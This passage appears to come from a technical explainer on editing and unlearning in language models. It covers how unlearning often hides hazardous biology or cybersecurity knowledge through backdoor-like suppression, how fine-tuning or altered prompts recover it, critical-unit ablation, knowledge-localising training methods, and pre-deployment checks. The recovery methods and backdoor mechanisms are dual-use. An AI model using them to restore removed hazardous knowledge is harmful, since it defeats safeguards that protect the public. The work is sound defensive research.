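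The average falls by only 2.3 points, but the model answers half as many immunology questions correctly as before. Immunology accounts for 20 of the 23 correct answers lost.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from three mixture-of-experts models by deleting some experts and retraining part of what remained. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall, which works out to a drop of roughly 20 points or more in those subjects. The other subjects lost between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

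Researchers can predict some of this damage by running the unedited model on a broad range of text and recording where each neuron has a strong positive or negative activation. They can then leave neurons that neighbouring subjects rely on out of the edit. After the edit, they should report results for each neighbouring sub-domain separately and set a limit on the damage to the worst-affected one.

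### Units a model cannot do without

Losing a handful of certain units can destroy a model's ability to use language. To find these units, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added random noise 100 times to the token vectors of one 30-token Wikipedia passage and measured how much each unit's activation changed on average. Starting with the most sensitive unit, they then set one more unit to zero at a time, keeping the earlier ones at zero, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

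This took between 3 and 45 units in each of 21 models. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Gemma, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. Four examples show the range:

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
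| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

Qin and colleagues found that perplexity rose about 2,200-fold in Qwen2.5 72B. Their abstract gives a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but their results show a rise of that size in Gemma 7B. The larger models still collapsed, and three with about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks afterwards. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn a few points, so the models had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

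Not all the units that Qin and colleagues studied are neurons in the usual sense, so the study does not show that a model collapses without three of its neurons. They count more than 1.1 billion units in Qwen2.5 72B, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most of the critical units belong to the output matrices of MLP blocks, mainly in the layers nearest the model's input and output. Such a unit may be one number in a block's output rather than a neuron.

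Perplexity stayed close to normal as the researchers removed the first few units, then jumped. They conclude that the critical units work as a group and can compensate when only one is missing. But perplexity would follow the same curve if only the last unit removed mattered, and the paper cites earlier work in which a single weight had a catastrophic effect. Either way, removing six units safely doesn't guarantee that removing a seventh will be safe.

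Random controls are unlikely to reveal this danger. Zeroing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually, but a random sample of 1,000 units from 1.1 billion has roughly a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of three critical units. Ranking units by activation or gradient also failed to find the critical sets.

An experimenter who accidentally ablated a critical unit could mistake the model's collapse for a loss of medical knowledge. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after every ablation would expose the mistake. Researchers could also identify a model's critical units once and exclude them from later edits. Qin and colleagues found the same units in a given model whatever the type or language of the passage, as long as it had more than 10 tokens. The units also remained critical after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

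### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Machine unlearning is training intended to make a model forget something, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually judge it by asking the model about the subject and checking that it fails. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and found that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

The models came from work on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual test, a model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave the text of the four answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

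The ranking alone is not conclusive. A model that had really forgotten the subject might still score above 25%, because some wrong answers are implausible to anyone who knows a little about computers. Shone and Dunlap got more direct evidence by comparing each neuron before and after the training, as in their audits. They found two main ways in which the training had suppressed the answers.

The first resembles a backdoor. Cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's later computation, so the model fails on that subject and works normally on others. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test seem to work this way.

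The second suppresses the answer near the output. After training with any of four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the model's layers, and the last layers then pushed it down. These methods had amplified neurons that are active on all kinds of text, making their activations 3 to 50 times as strong as before, or hundreds of times in the case of TAR.

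Shone and Dunlap tested these explanations by undoing the changes. In several models, returning a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. In models trained with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal activations in a common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

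The second result is especially convincing because a single direction used for every question cannot contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. The answers must still have been elsewhere in the model. Restoring neurons could itself bring back some knowledge, although a few dozen neurons could hardly bring back much. The nine models that didn't rank the right answer first on most questions may have lost more of the knowledge, or the training may have hidden it better.

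### Why a failed answer does not prove deletion

A model can fail to give an answer without losing any knowledge. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier edition of *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The weights had not changed, so the knowledge was intact. Suppressing a single learned feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%.

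Stronger tests try to recover the knowledge, most easily by changing the questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft Research study in which models seemed to have forgotten facts on standard tests, but not when given altered questions and strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered these facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That is the highest rate they found, so it doesn't show how often standard tests mislead.

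A more rigorous test is to retrain a copy of the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then ask it about others that can't be inferred from them. If it can now answer these too, it must have retained them after unlearning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

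Retraining on unrelated text can also undo much of the effect of unlearning. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, pushes a model's activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. Jin and colleagues used it to lower Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 83.2% to 44.1%. After they fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science parts removed, accuracy rose to 78.3%.

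A model that never learned a subject will still learn it from enough text about it. The most informative test is therefore to compare how much text a model needs to recover a subject it has unlearned with how much a model trained without that subject needs to learn it.

### Gathering knowledge in removable parts

Unlearning is difficult partly because the knowledge is already spread through the model. Developers can instead train a model so that chosen knowledge gathers in parts they can later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version of this method, tested on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After they removed these neurons and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher on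 hazardous-biology text and 0.032 higher on general educational text, or about 20% and 3% higher in perplexity.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some neurons and attention heads in every layer for biology. The training followed three rules:

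- Articles confidently labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts.
- The reserved parts were off during articles confidently labelled as something else, so the model learned to manage without them.
- Articles with uncertain labels trained the whole model.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

Biology can instead be filtered out of the training data, but then the whole model learns from any article the filter misses. Selective gradient masking is more robust to such mistakes. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the parts of the model reserved for Spanish. The Wikipedia model also offered a better balance between losing biology and keeping other knowledge than two models trained on filtered data. Its errors on biology rose broadly across the text rather than in a few extreme cases.

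The clearest evidence of removal is how much biology text each model needed to return to normal performance on the subject:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The model relearned biology as slowly as one trained on data with biology and three neighbouring subjects filtered out. The main drawback was that training on general knowledge became 6% less efficient. Developers must also choose the subject before training begins. The model was tiny by current standards, but in the story experiment, less knowledge leaked into the other parts of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The study also does not show that the method could separate closely related subjects, such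 as virology and immunology.

Jin and colleagues developed REX, a method for pretrained mixture-of-experts models. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text activates more than general text does. They then train the model further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and training the original experts on general text without the new ones. Finally, they delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

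They tested how well the removal lasted through the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. The figures show accuracy on hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Original | REX, before and after fine-tuning | RMU, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

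The new experts held much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the Qwen model before fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues also ran a random control in Intern-S2, which scored 79.4% after the relocation training. Deleting eight random original experts per layer lowered accuracy to 78.9%, while deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%.

The RMU clean-up caused the rest of the fall in Intern-S2, from 64.3% to 29.6%. Most of the model's initial reduction therefore depended on RMU, an unlearning method whose effects ordinary fine-tuning can largely reverse. This may explain why Intern-S2 recovered more hazardous knowledge than the other two models.

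The fine-tuning comparison also favours REX, because Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Those experts could therefore absorb much of the knowledge that returned. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them. The results show that a developer can continue training a model without undoing most of the removal, but they don't show how much of the removed knowledge others could restore by fine-tuning the released model.

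REX can damage unrelated abilities as well as neighbouring subjects. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its accuracy on school maths from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

People with access to a model's internals can also weaken its safeguards. Developers can reduce this risk by removing hazardous knowledge before they release the weights.

### Checks before deployment

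A developer who plans to rely on a neuron-level change in a deployed model should make several checks:

1. **Try simpler methods.** If a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning works as well, the change to the neurons adds risk for no benefit.
2. **Set limits in advance.** The developer should decide which neighbouring sub-domains matter and how much accuracy each may lose before seeing any results. It is easy to find excuses for a loss afterwards.
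3. **Read long answers.** Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 forum post, tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. One reason could be that small errors accumulate. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, a single-token answer would almost always be fine, but a 200-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one error.
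4. **Repeat the safety tests.** This applies even when the change has nothing to do with safety, since the same neurons may support both.
5. **Try to recover anything the change should have removed.** The developer should reword the questions, compare the probabilities of full answers, and retrain a copy on part of the missing knowledge.
6. **Inspect the model's internals as well as its answers.** Shone and Dunlap gave a Claude agent 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours. According to 凤凰网, it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also steer each model along the main directions of change from fine-tuning, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well.
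7. **Test again after every update.** Later fine-tuning can weaken an edit or bring back suppressed knowledge. The developer should also keep the original weights, in case a problem appears only after release.
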